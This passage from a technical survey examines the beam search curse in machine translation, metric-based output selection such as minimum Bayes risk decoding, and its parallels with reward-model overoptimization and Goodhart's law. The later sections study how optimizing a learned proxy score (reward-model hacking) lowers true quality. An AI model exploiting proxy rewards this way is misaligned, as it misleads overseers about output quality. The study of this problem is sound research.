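They also designed an approximation that makes no more calls to the model than ordinary beam search. It fills the beam one place at a time. The first place must go to a continuation of the output that ranked first at the previous step, the second to a continuation of one of the top two, and so on. A promising output therefore survives one bad token. On CNN/DM, a collection of news articles with summaries, this raised ROUGE-L from 40.6 to 40.7 at width 5 and from 39.9 to 40.2 at width 20. The wider beam was still worse than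 the narrower one because the method changes which outputs survive but not the likelihood score.

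## Replacing likelihood with a learned quality measure

Length corrections stop quality from collapsing at wide beams, but they do little to help the decoder choose among full-length translations. Some researchers therefore stopped maximizing likelihood and chose outputs with a quality metric instead. In early experiments, professional translators found fewer errors in outputs chosen with BLEURT, a neural metric, than in those from beam search. But a metric trained on human ratings is also a proxy, and in several experiments, choosing outputs by metric raised the metric's score but produced worse translations than ordinary decoding.

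### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the output that is most similar, on average, to the other outputs the model produces. The method was common in statistical translation, and Eikema and Aziz proposed a version for neural models that uses random samples. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, describe how it works:

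1. Draw a number of random translations from the model, such as 100.
2. Take one of them as the candidate, and use a metric to score it against every translation in the set, as if each were a human reference.
3. Average these scores.
4. Do the same for every other candidate, and return the one with the highest average.

If u(h, y) is the metric's score for candidate h against translation y, the average over N samples is

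(u(h, y₁) + u(h, y₂) + … + u(h, y_N)) / N

Suppose the "Guten Morgen" model from the introduction produces "good morning", "good day" and a blank. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 1. The scores are not symmetric because a metric can treat the candidate and the reference differently.

| Candidate | Against "good morning" | Against "good day" | Against the blank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
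| "good morning" | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 |
| "good day" | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The blank is this model's most probable output, but it comes last because it resembles neither of the others. "Good morning" wins.

The model's probabilities still matter because more probable outputs appear more often among the samples and so carry more weight in the average. The method assumes that the samples resemble what human translators would write. If most samples share a mistake, a candidate with that mistake can score highest.

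Comparing the samples with one another also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 samples, each source sentence requires a million comparisons. Reranking the samples with a quality estimation metric, which scores a translation against the source sentence and needs no reference, takes only 1,000 scores. But without comparisons between samples, an odd translation that the metric mistakenly scores highly can win even if it resembles none of the others.

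### Human ratings against beam search

In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) compared beam search with minimum Bayes risk decoding for translating English and German news. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence and tried several metrics, including chrF, which counts shared character sequences, and YiSi, which matches words by numerical representations of their meaning. Nine professional translators marked the errors. A major error counted as 5 points and most minor errors as 1, so lower scores are better.

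| Output | Error score, English to German | Error score, German to English | Log-likelihood, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 4 | 2.03 | 0.35 | −11.5 |
| Chosen by BLEU | 1.86 | 0.32 | −11.2 |
| Chosen by chrF | 2.14 | 0.38 | −13.2 |
| Chosen by YiSi | 2.45 | 0.31 | −11.4 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 1.66 | 0.27 | −24.4 |
| Human translation | 0.39 | 0.45 | −38.0 |

Choosing translations with BLEURT gave the best results in both directions, and its advantage over beam search was statistically significant for English to German. Major errors in which a term did not suit its context fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions fell from 18 to 7. The chosen translations were far less probable than the beam search outputs, so favoring likelihood had led the decoder away from better translations.

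They also had much lower BLEU scores, 25.4 against 34.3, because they used different words from the reference. A fall in BLEU is therefore poor evidence that selecting outputs with a neural metric made the translations worse.

Results depend heavily on the choice of metric. Amrhein and Sennrich note that BEER worked best among the non-neural metrics in Eikema and Aziz's *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). In the table above, selecting English-to-German translations by YiSi raised their YiSi scores but produced worse translations than beam search.

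Freitag and colleagues found larger failures in a second evaluation, in which three professional translators rated English-to-German outputs from 0 to 6. This time, higher scores are better. The small model has 93 million parameters and the large one 375 million. The team reranked the large model's samples with the 2020 and 2021 versions of COMET-QE, a quality estimation metric.

| Selection method | Score on the metric used, beam search → selected | Human rating, beam search → selected |
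|---|---|---|
| BLEURT, large model | 71.6 → 79.0 | 4.47 → 4.67 |
| BLEURT, small model | 69.7 → 70.5 | 4.31 → 3.55 |
| COMET-QE 2020, large model | 36.0 → 60.6 | 4.47 → 4.05 |
| COMET-QE 2021, large model | 10.9 → 12.8 | 4.47 → 3.44 |

In the last three rows, the metric's score rose, but the human rating fell below that of beam search. Both versions of COMET-QE also scored the chosen outputs above a human translation, which received 39.7 from the 2020 version and 11.4 from the 2021 version. Some of the chosen outputs had serious errors or were unrelated to the source.

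The small model's failure probably comes from poor samples. Poor samples can't fully explain the failure with COMET-QE, because using BLEURT yielded better translations from the large model's samples.

These results match part of the beam search curse. They show a higher proxy score with lower quality, but they don't show quality falling as selection gets stronger. Random samples are usually worse than beam search outputs, so the best of 1,000 samples by COMET-QE could be worse than a beam search output and still better than a typical sample. To settle this, people would have to rate outputs chosen from pools of different sizes, but Freitag and colleagues measured the effect of pool size only with BLEURT.

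### Larger pools and direct search

The BLEURT score of minimum Bayes risk decoding rose as the pool of random samples grew, and it was still rising at 1,000 samples. It was already higher than beam search's score with 8 samples for English to German and 13 for German to English. Freitag and colleagues contrast this with beam search, where accuracy usually stops improving below a width of 10. But the comparison is not quite fair, because they used BLEURT both to choose the outputs and to judge them. Likelihood, which beam search uses to choose its outputs, also rises when the beam widens.

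Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, searched for high metric scores while the translation was still under construction. A metric can only score a finished translation, so they trained a value network to predict the final score from an unfinished one. They used it in three ways:

- Value-guided beam search ranks partial outputs by a weighted sum of length-normalized likelihood and predicted score.
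- Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations before it chooses each token. It repeatedly follows a promising branch, adds a new continuation, and uses the predicted score to update the branch. After a fixed number of rounds, it commits to one token.
- Sampling with reranking draws complete translations and keeps the one with the highest predicted score.

They tested BLEU, which needs a reference translation, and Multilingual BERTScore, a metric they designed to compare the translation directly with the source. Because Multilingual BERTScore needs no reference, the program could also use the real score instead of a prediction. The table gives English-to-German results from a separate search for each metric.

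| Method | BLEU | Multilingual BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 25.99 | 83.02 |
| Beam search | 27.75 | 83.40 |
| Value-guided beam search | 27.17 | 85.10 |
| Tree search, predicted score | 27.47 | 84.97 |
| Reranking, predicted score | 26.03 | 84.49 |
| Reranking, real score | – | 85.11 |
| Tree search, real score | – | 85.76 |
| Human translation | – | 81.36 |

Beam search was best for BLEU, but every method that used a predicted or real score beat it on Multilingual BERTScore. BLEU is hard to predict because the value network has to score a translation without the reference. When Leblond and colleagues gave the network the reference and a finished translation, its average error was 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.111 with the source sentence in place of the reference, and 0.112 when the translation was also unfinished, so predicting the rest of the translation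 was not the main difficulty.

Multilingual BERTScore is an obviously flawed target, since human translations score lower on it than greedy outputs. Leblond and colleagues observed that it favours word-for-word translation. This preference helped at first but led to less natural text with enough search. They had no human ratings to measure the effect.

More computation kept raising the score when the program used the metric itself. The reranking score for English to German rose from 81.77 with one run of the network per token to 85.89 with 300. For metrics that need a reference translation, the program had to rely on the value network, and performance soon stopped improving and then declined.

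An even clearer decline appeared when they varied how much value-guided beam search relied on the value network. They measured English to French translations with BERTScore, which compares a translation with its reference. The score was 90.74 with no weight on the value network, peaked at 90.84 with equal weight on likelihood and the value network, and fell to 76.22 with all the weight on the value network. Random text scored 70.55. As in the beam search curse, a small gain was followed by a large loss, but BERTScore is another automatic metric, not human judgment.

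### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich used minimum Bayes risk decoding to look for faults in COMET. If a metric is insensitive to some kind of error, decoding with it should select translations with that error more often. They sampled 100 translations for each of about 1,000 German and 1,000 English sentences, then compared those selected using COMET with those selected from the same samples using BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF.

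The translations COMET selected often had wrong numbers and names, even when most of the samples had them right. In one German sentence, a musician left his band in 1970, but COMET selected a translation that gave 1980. In another, the Algerian president's name changed from Tebboune to Tebboene. Manual checks confirmed errors in 4.4% of numbers when BLEU selected the translations, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with the 2021 version.

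Beam search translated numbers more accurately than any of these methods. The lower quality of random samples explains part of that gap, but it can't explain the difference between COMET and BLEU, because both metrics were used to choose from the same samples.

To confirm the cause, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to correct translations and measured how far the 2020 COMET score fell. Altering a number lowered it by 0.037 on average, altering a name by 0.068, and altering an ordinary noun by 0.232. Changing a year can mislead a reader more than misspelling a noun, but altering numbers lowered the score only about a sixth as much as altering nouns. Numbers still had much less effect than nouns when Amrhein and Sennrich replaced the random samples with human references, so poor samples did not cause the difference.

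Amrhein and Sennrich then retrained COMET with about 61,000 additional examples in which they corrupted a number or a name and lowered the human score. This made the metric more sensitive to such errors, but the translations chosen with it still matched the correct numbers and names less often than those from beam search. The problem is hard to fix even when the fault is known, and other faults may be harder to notice. They also noticed some reversed meanings and nonsensical German compounds, but did not count them.

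Nobody rated these translations for overall quality, so the experiment establishes an increase in specific serious errors and not a general decline.

### Choosing and judging with related metrics

A metric's score is a poor test of outputs that the same metric selected. Researchers often judge them with a different metric instead, but this is only safe if the two metrics have different flaws. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, tested this with Tower-v2-7B, a language model for translation. They drew 20 candidates per sentence and applied minimum Bayes risk decoding. The results for English to Chinese were:

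| Output | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| Chosen by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

The translations selected with each neural metric scored highest on that same metric. A gain of more than one COMET point normally means people are over 90% likely to prefer the new system, but Pombal and colleagues warn that this rule no longer holds when COMET is used to select the translations. English to Chinese was also their most extreme case. In the other three directions, translations selected with COMET scored above greedy search on BLEURT, and those selected with BLEURT did so on COMET. This agreement is limited evidence of better quality, because the two metrics were trained on similar data and may share the same faults.

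The distortion came from the roughly one-third of sentences for which COMET rose and chrF fell. For about 63% of all sentences, the two metrics still agreed on whether the translation had improved. Language models used as judges showed the same problem. When Prometheus 2 selected Chinese-to-English translations, the score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

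At a 2024 translation competition, a larger Tower system that used COMET to select its translations came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. This is evidence that the metrics overstated its quality. It does not show that selection made the translations worse, because the human evaluators ranked the system against its competitors, not against its own unselected outputs.

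Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) did make that comparison in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They drew 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and used individual metrics to choose among them. Human raters then marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs.

Selection by a single metric was not generally better than greedy search. In four cases it was significantly worse:

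- MetricX, a Google metric, for Chinese to English
- its version without references, for English to Malayalam
- a COMET variant for African languages, for English to Swahili
- a COMET variant for Indian languages, for English to Malayalam

In these four cases, quality fell in absolute terms, but other neural metrics scored the outputs significantly higher than those from greedy search.

The ratings suggest that the metrics reward fluent text too much. In Chinese user reviews translated with MetricX selection, the fluency error score fell from 0.51 to 0.22, but the accuracy error score rose from 1.23 to 2.36. For example, when a seller wrote that an order had not shipped yet, MetricX selected a translation that said the item was out of stock.

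These results conflict with Freitag and colleagues' success with BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier gains came mostly from better fluency and style. Modern language models already write fluently, so selection has less to improve and the metric's faults matter more. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different metrics, translation models and baselines. Only one person rated each translation, which makes individual results less certain.

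### Combining metrics

Kovacs and colleagues got better results when they selected translations with several metrics together. Each metric ranks all 128 translations, and the program returns the one with the best average rank. A translation that comes first under one metric and 100th under another has an average rank of 50.5, so it loses to one that comes tenth under both.

The best combination included neural metrics as well as BLEU and chrF. Human raters found it significantly better than greedy search overall, and it was the best method tested in five of the six language pairs. In the seller example, two metrics scored the wrong translation highly but two others did not, and the combination selected a correct one. Averaging helps because the metrics make different mistakes, so it would help less against a fault that most of them share.

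Pombal and colleagues kept the selection step unchanged and tried to correct the scores afterwards. They trained a program to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using translations that COMET had not selected. They then replaced the real score with the predicted one. On the 2024 competition data, agreement with human rankings barely changed, from 0.8277 to 0.8278, where 1 is complete agreement. Among the strongest systems, it rose from 0.6775 to 0.6846. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.8656 across all systems, but it was the best of many versions they compared on the same data.

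Another option is to collect human ratings of selected translations and train a new metric on them. Kovacs and colleagues point out that this would be slow and expensive, and that the new metric might work only for the translation model and selection method that produced the training examples.

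## How the curse compares with reward-model overoptimization

The beam search curse fits the definition of overoptimization in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), because likelihood keeps rising past a certain beam width while translation quality falls. The curse most resembles reward-model overoptimization in the shape of the curve and the kind of error behind it. The comparison is weaker on where the proxy comes from, because nobody trained likelihood to measure quality, and even a perfect translation model can rank a bad translation first.

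### Who draws the comparison

Researchers have published most parts of this comparison separately. *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* calls likelihood a proxy for utility, or how good an output is for a given task. It gives three reasons why the two don't always match: training is imperfect, the inputs may differ from the training data, and the goal may change after training, as when developers want non-toxic text from a model that learned to imitate all kinds of text.

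The paper illustrates the gap with an invented model, trained before Joe Biden became president, that is asked for the shortest name of a US president. Greedy search returns "James", and beam search finds the most probable answer, "John". The correct answer, "Joe", has a very low probability, so no search for the most probable answer would find it.

The paper concludes that likelihood strongly predicts utility when the inputs and the goal haven't changed, and it recommends beam search in such cases. But its tests used the outputs of ordinary decoders, not those of exact search, so the correlation is weak evidence about the more probable outputs that a wider search would find.

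Other papers come closer to linking the curse with Goodhart's law. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) relates the best beam width for reasoning problems to reward-model overoptimization, but does not discuss the curse in translation. Meister and colleagues' list of the published explanations for the curse covers a bias towards short outputs, the design of the models and their training, but not Goodhart's law.

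Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe a beam search failure as overoptimization, but in a different kind of model. They studied direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the one people preferred. They show mathematically that searching such a model for probable outputs is equivalent to searching with a reward. A modest beam improved the answers, but wider beams made them longer and less likely to win comparisons with other answers.

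Calling the beam search curse in translation a case of Goodhart's law is therefore an interpretation that combines these separate results. Its value depends on how well the details match.

### Best-of-n sampling

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a program optimizes a reward model too hard. Because human ratings are expensive, they had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters judge 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these judgments, optimized against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

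In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n random answers and the program returns the one with the highest proxy score. Like beam width, n sets how strongly the program optimizes the proxy while the language model stays fixed. Gao and colleagues call beam search a variant of best-of-n.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the returned answers have moved from the language model's own distribution. For best-of-n it is

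KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

If d is the square root of this number, the gold score, measured from its starting level, follows the curve

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α sets the initial rise and β the later decline. The curve peaks at d = α / (2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the curve's shape.

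| Answers sampled | KL | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The decline under best-of-n sampling is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Translation quality can fall much faster under beam search, as it did when Murray and Chiang widened the beam from 150 to 1,000. Best-of-n can select an empty output only if one of its random samples is empty, whereas a wide enough beam always contains the empty output.

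Ott and colleagues' random-sampling experiment is a closer match, because keeping the most probable of many random translations is best-of-n sampling with likelihood as the proxy. BLEU eventually fell there too. Their largest sample, 10,000 translations, corresponds to a KL of 8.2, well within the range that Gao and colleagues tested.

Gao and colleagues could also vary the proxy and the language model separately. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so quality declined less. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Translation researchers cannot vary the two separately, because the same network generates and scores the translations.

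### Why KL divergence doesn't carry over

KL divergence is a misleading measure of optimization for beam search. If a program always returns the same output y for an input, its KL from the model is −log P(y | x). In the "Guten Morgen" model from the introduction, this is 1.39 for the blank and 1.53 for "good morning". Exact search, which returns the blank, therefore has a lower KL than a narrow beam, which returns "good morning", even though exact search optimizes likelihood harder and its output is worse. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods of optimization, and here ranking by KL would wrongly make exact search the weaker optimizer.

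This matters because developers often add a KL penalty when they train a language model with a reward, to keep it from drifting too far. Suppose the reward is log-likelihood and the penalty has weight b. The best distribution is then proportional to

P(y | x)^(1 + 1/b)

With b = 1/9, for example, the exponent is 10, which sharpens the "Guten Morgen" model enough that it usually outputs the blank. A penalty for moving away from the model does little to prevent the blank when it is already the model's most probable output.

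### Scores as quality plus noise

Dalal and colleagues explain the harm from wide beams with a simple model of errors. A program generates several possible next steps in a solution and scores each one:

score = true quality + noise

One candidate is correct, and its quality exceeds that of the others by a gap Δ. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With many wrong candidates, at least one is likely to get a lucky score. Among n candidates, luck raises the best wrong score by about σ × √(2 log(n − 1)). Setting this equal to the gap gives the largest useful pool:

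n = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

The limit is about 8 candidates if the gap is twice the noise, and 91 if it is three times the noise. Their version of beam search generates k² candidates at width k, so these limits correspond to widths of 2 and 9. A modest improvement in the scorer can therefore allow a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues tested three language models on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One of their two scorers used perplexity, which depends on the average log-probability per token and so ranks candidates much as length-normalized likelihood does. The other was a process reward model, which another team had trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

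| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward, width 1 | Process reward, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

When perplexity was the score, widening the beam lowered Llama's result by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. When the process reward model provided the score, all three models gained between 3.4 and 8.9 points. The search method was the same, so the difference comes from the score. Koehn and Knowles had pointed to a similar contrast in translation, where wider beams helped phrase-based systems and harmed neural ones.

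The gains appear in all three models, but the losses are less certain. At width 4, the standard errors for perplexity are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, so either drop could be due to chance.

Dalal and colleagues did not test widths above 4, because a run on one subject at width 4 took about a week on one graphics processor. With the process reward model, accuracy was highest at the widest beam, so the experiment does not show where it would start to fall. They also did not measure the gap or the noise directly, so the results agree with the formula but do not test its exact predictions.

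Wide search can still fail when a process reward model guides it. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) derives a lower bound on the probability that every partial solution in the beam is a dead end. This can happen when the pool contains enough dead ends to fill the beam and enough of them receive inflated scores.

### What independent noise cannot explain

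Noise of this kind can't make the top-scoring candidate worse, on average, than one picked at random. Suppose every candidate's noise comes from the same distribution and has nothing to do with its quality. Take any two candidates and swap their noise. If the worse one had the top score before the swap, the better one has it afterwards. Both arrangements are equally likely, so the better candidate gets the top score at least as often as the worse one.

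The table applies this to Dalal and colleagues' model, with a gap equal to twice the noise and one correct candidate in each pool.

| Candidates | Top score is correct | Random pick is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 59% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 32% | 1% |

Selection remains far better than chance beyond the supposed limit of 8 candidates, which is the pool size at which the best wrong score is expected to match the correct candidate's score. Accuracy falls in the table because every pool contains only one correct candidate, regardless of size. When a program draws more samples from the same model, the share of correct candidates should stay roughly constant, and normally distributed noise then makes the top score more reliable as the pool grows.

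If Llama's fall from 59.7% to 54.3% is real, it therefore needs another explanation. Dalal and colleagues argue that the noise is independent because the program samples and scores each candidate separately. Doing so makes the errors independent of one another, but each error can still depend on the candidate's content. If familiar phrasing gets a better perplexity score than correct reasoning, the same kind of wrong step will score well every time.

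Scoring partial outputs is another possible cause. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs cases where beam search does much worse than a suitable sampling method, even though the scores have no estimation error. A score can correctly summarize all the ways a partial output might continue and still be a poor guide to its best continuation.

The evidence for systematic error is much stronger in translation. Random samples from Eikema and Aziz's models were blank only about once in several thousand draws, whereas exact search returned a blank for more than half of Stahlberg and Byrne's sentences. The models differ, but the gap is large enough to show that exact search does far worse than random selection, which independent noise can't explain.

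The success of length corrections also suggests that the errors were related to length. Murray and Chiang removed nearly all of the decline by adding a fixed reward for each word, and a correction based only on length could not have done this otherwise.

The smaller declines are harder to interpret. In Britz and colleagues' experiment, BLEU at width 100 was still above the greedy score. That result doesn't show selection doing worse than chance, so it can't rule out independent noise.

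### Regressional and extremal errors

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give names to these two kinds of failure. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is the goal plus noise. Selecting a high proxy score then also selects lucky noise, so the goal improves by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues derive how much less for the case where quality and noise are both normally distributed. Each additional point of proxy score brings an average quality gain of

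variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If true quality and noise have equal variance, half of each point gained on the proxy is a gain in true quality. That gain shrinks as noise increases but never becomes negative, so regressional Goodhart of this kind can't produce a quality curve that rises and then falls.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches outputs for which the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues think it is the main cause of the decline in their experiments. For example, a reward model trained on examples in which longer answers were better might give high scores to answers that are far too long.

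Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal Goodhart, and translation has a plausible example of each. In the first, the learned relationship between proxy and goal is only approximately right, and selection favors outputs where the error matters. The excess probability of the end token has almost no effect on the training loss, but it can determine which output ranks first. In the second, the relationship itself changes at the extreme. When probability is spread over a million good translations, a rare blank output or copy of the source may have the highest likelihood even if the model's estimates are accurate.

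Wu and colleagues found that likelihood was a useful guide to quality among random translations but not among the ten most probable ones, which is the pattern extremal Goodhart would produce. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general problem as optimizing so hard that the output is no longer typical, and Eikema and Aziz make the same criticism of the mode.

Best-of-n selection can appear to work well in tests with few samples and still fail this way with more. Suppose a model produces a blank output once in 10,000 draws, and the blank always scores highest when it appears. Selection would return a blank 0.1% of the time with 10 samples, 9.5% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000.

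The other two variants in the classification do not fit the curse. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes in the process that connects the proxy to the goal, but beam search only selects among possible outputs. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, and a translation decoder has no goals of its own.

### The size of the largest errors

Whether optimization eventually becomes harmful can also depend on how large the rarest errors are. Heavy-tailed errors are usually moderate but occasionally enormous, while light-tailed errors are rarely far from their typical size. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tail of the error determines whether the law applies in its weak form, in which further optimization is useless, or its strong form, in which it is harmful.

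*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a program that accepts only answers scoring above a rising threshold. If errors in the score are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail, average quality returns to its starting level, because almost every accepted answer owes its score to a huge error. It does not fall below that level. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, average quality keeps rising as long as better answers exist.

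Heavy tails are a poor explanation for the curse, because a log-likelihood can never exceed zero and blank outputs win through a small but consistent advantage. In Shi and colleagues' model with label smoothing, the blank beat a typical 20-word translation by only about 0.8 in log-probability.

Systematic error may matter more than extreme error for reward models too. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that the scores were consistent with light tails. They add that errors in practice do not seem to be independent of quality, and their guarantee that optimization keeps improving the answers requires that independence.

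### When more search is safe

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can work very well with the right n but gets worse past a threshold. They measure the reward model's accuracy by its average squared error on the language model's own answers. This average can be low even when the reward model is badly wrong about a rare answer, and likelihood training has the same weakness. If a language model produces a blank once in 7,600 draws, as Shi and colleagues' unsmoothed model did, a reward model that scores the blank 1 instead of 0 adds only 0.00013 to its average squared error.

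Their results also depend on coverage, which describes how readily the language model produces the desired answers. For an ideal policy, meaning a way of choosing answers that serves as the standard of comparison, the coverage number is

C = average of (probability under the ideal policy / probability under the model)

The average is over answers from the ideal policy, and a lower number is better. If the policy always returns one exact translation that the model produces once in a million draws, C is a million. If any good translation will do and half of the model's outputs are good, C can be as low as 2. In the worst cases, every selection method loses at least

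¼ × √(C × average squared error)

in true reward compared with the ideal policy. This bound applies for values of C from 16 upwards. Trying to find the single best translation therefore makes errors in the score more costly, although a user would be satisfied with any of the good ones.

Huang, Block and colleagues propose a method that penalizes raising an answer's probability far above what the language model gave it. If a program raised no answer's probability by more than a factor of 50, a blank answer that occurs once in 7,600 draws would still appear in less than 1% of outputs. On school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, but it did not fall with the new method. The extra computation is safe because the method stops pursuing a higher proxy score beyond a certain point.

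He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give guarantees for beam search itself in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*. Their method ranks partial answers by likelihood and uses a reward model only to choose among the finished ones. They assume a single best answer whose opening is more probable than every other opening of the same length, by at least a fixed average margin per token.

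This condition makes the curse unlikely. If it holds, each token of the best answer is the most probable one at its position, so greedy search using the exact probabilities would find it. The program needs a more careful search only because it estimates the probabilities from samples. He, Cheng and colleagues also show that, without the condition, in some cases a beam of width 1 loses the best answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples the program draws.

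All answers in the analysis have the same length, so a blank is never an alternative to a full answer. The guarantee therefore does not cover ordinary translation, where outputs vary in length and a good translation may have an improbable opening.

Their improved version of beam search discards tokens whose estimated probability is below a threshold, much like Cohen and Beck's rule against improbable tokens. They prove that ordinary beam search sometimes needs many more samples than this version. But their proof uses a case with a vocabulary far larger than 50⁴ (6.25 million) tokens, so it may not apply to real language models.

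### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that improving the proxy should eventually cure reward-model overoptimization but need not cure the beam search curse. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a proxy that matched the gold model exactly would always select the answer with the highest gold score, so more optimization could not lower that score. A perfect model of translation data, however, could still rank a rare blank output or copy of the source first.

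Preference-trained models lie between the two, since their training makes likelihood act partly as a reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied such models trained without a separate reward model and found that their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, followed the curve Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning.

The same study found that a length correction did not reduce overoptimization and might have made it worse. In translation, length corrections removed most of the decline. Length is probably the main systematic error in translation likelihood but only one of several in preference-trained models. The direction of the error can also differ, since translation models favor outputs that are too short, while the wide beams Rafailov and colleagues tested made answers longer.

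Beam search also leaves the model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts it to earn more reward. A trained model can therefore come to write answers that it would almost never have produced before. Best-of-n is the better comparison for beam search because it doesn't change the model either. But Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between proxy and gold scores under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so the gold score can rise and then fall without retraining.

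The failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. Empty translations are obvious to any reader, and a simple program can count them. An overlong answer from a reward-trained model may still look helpful, and the fluent translations that MetricX selected contained errors that a reader could find only by checking the source. Some wide-beam failures are also less obvious, such as the hallucinations that Wang and Sennrich needed native German speakers to identify.
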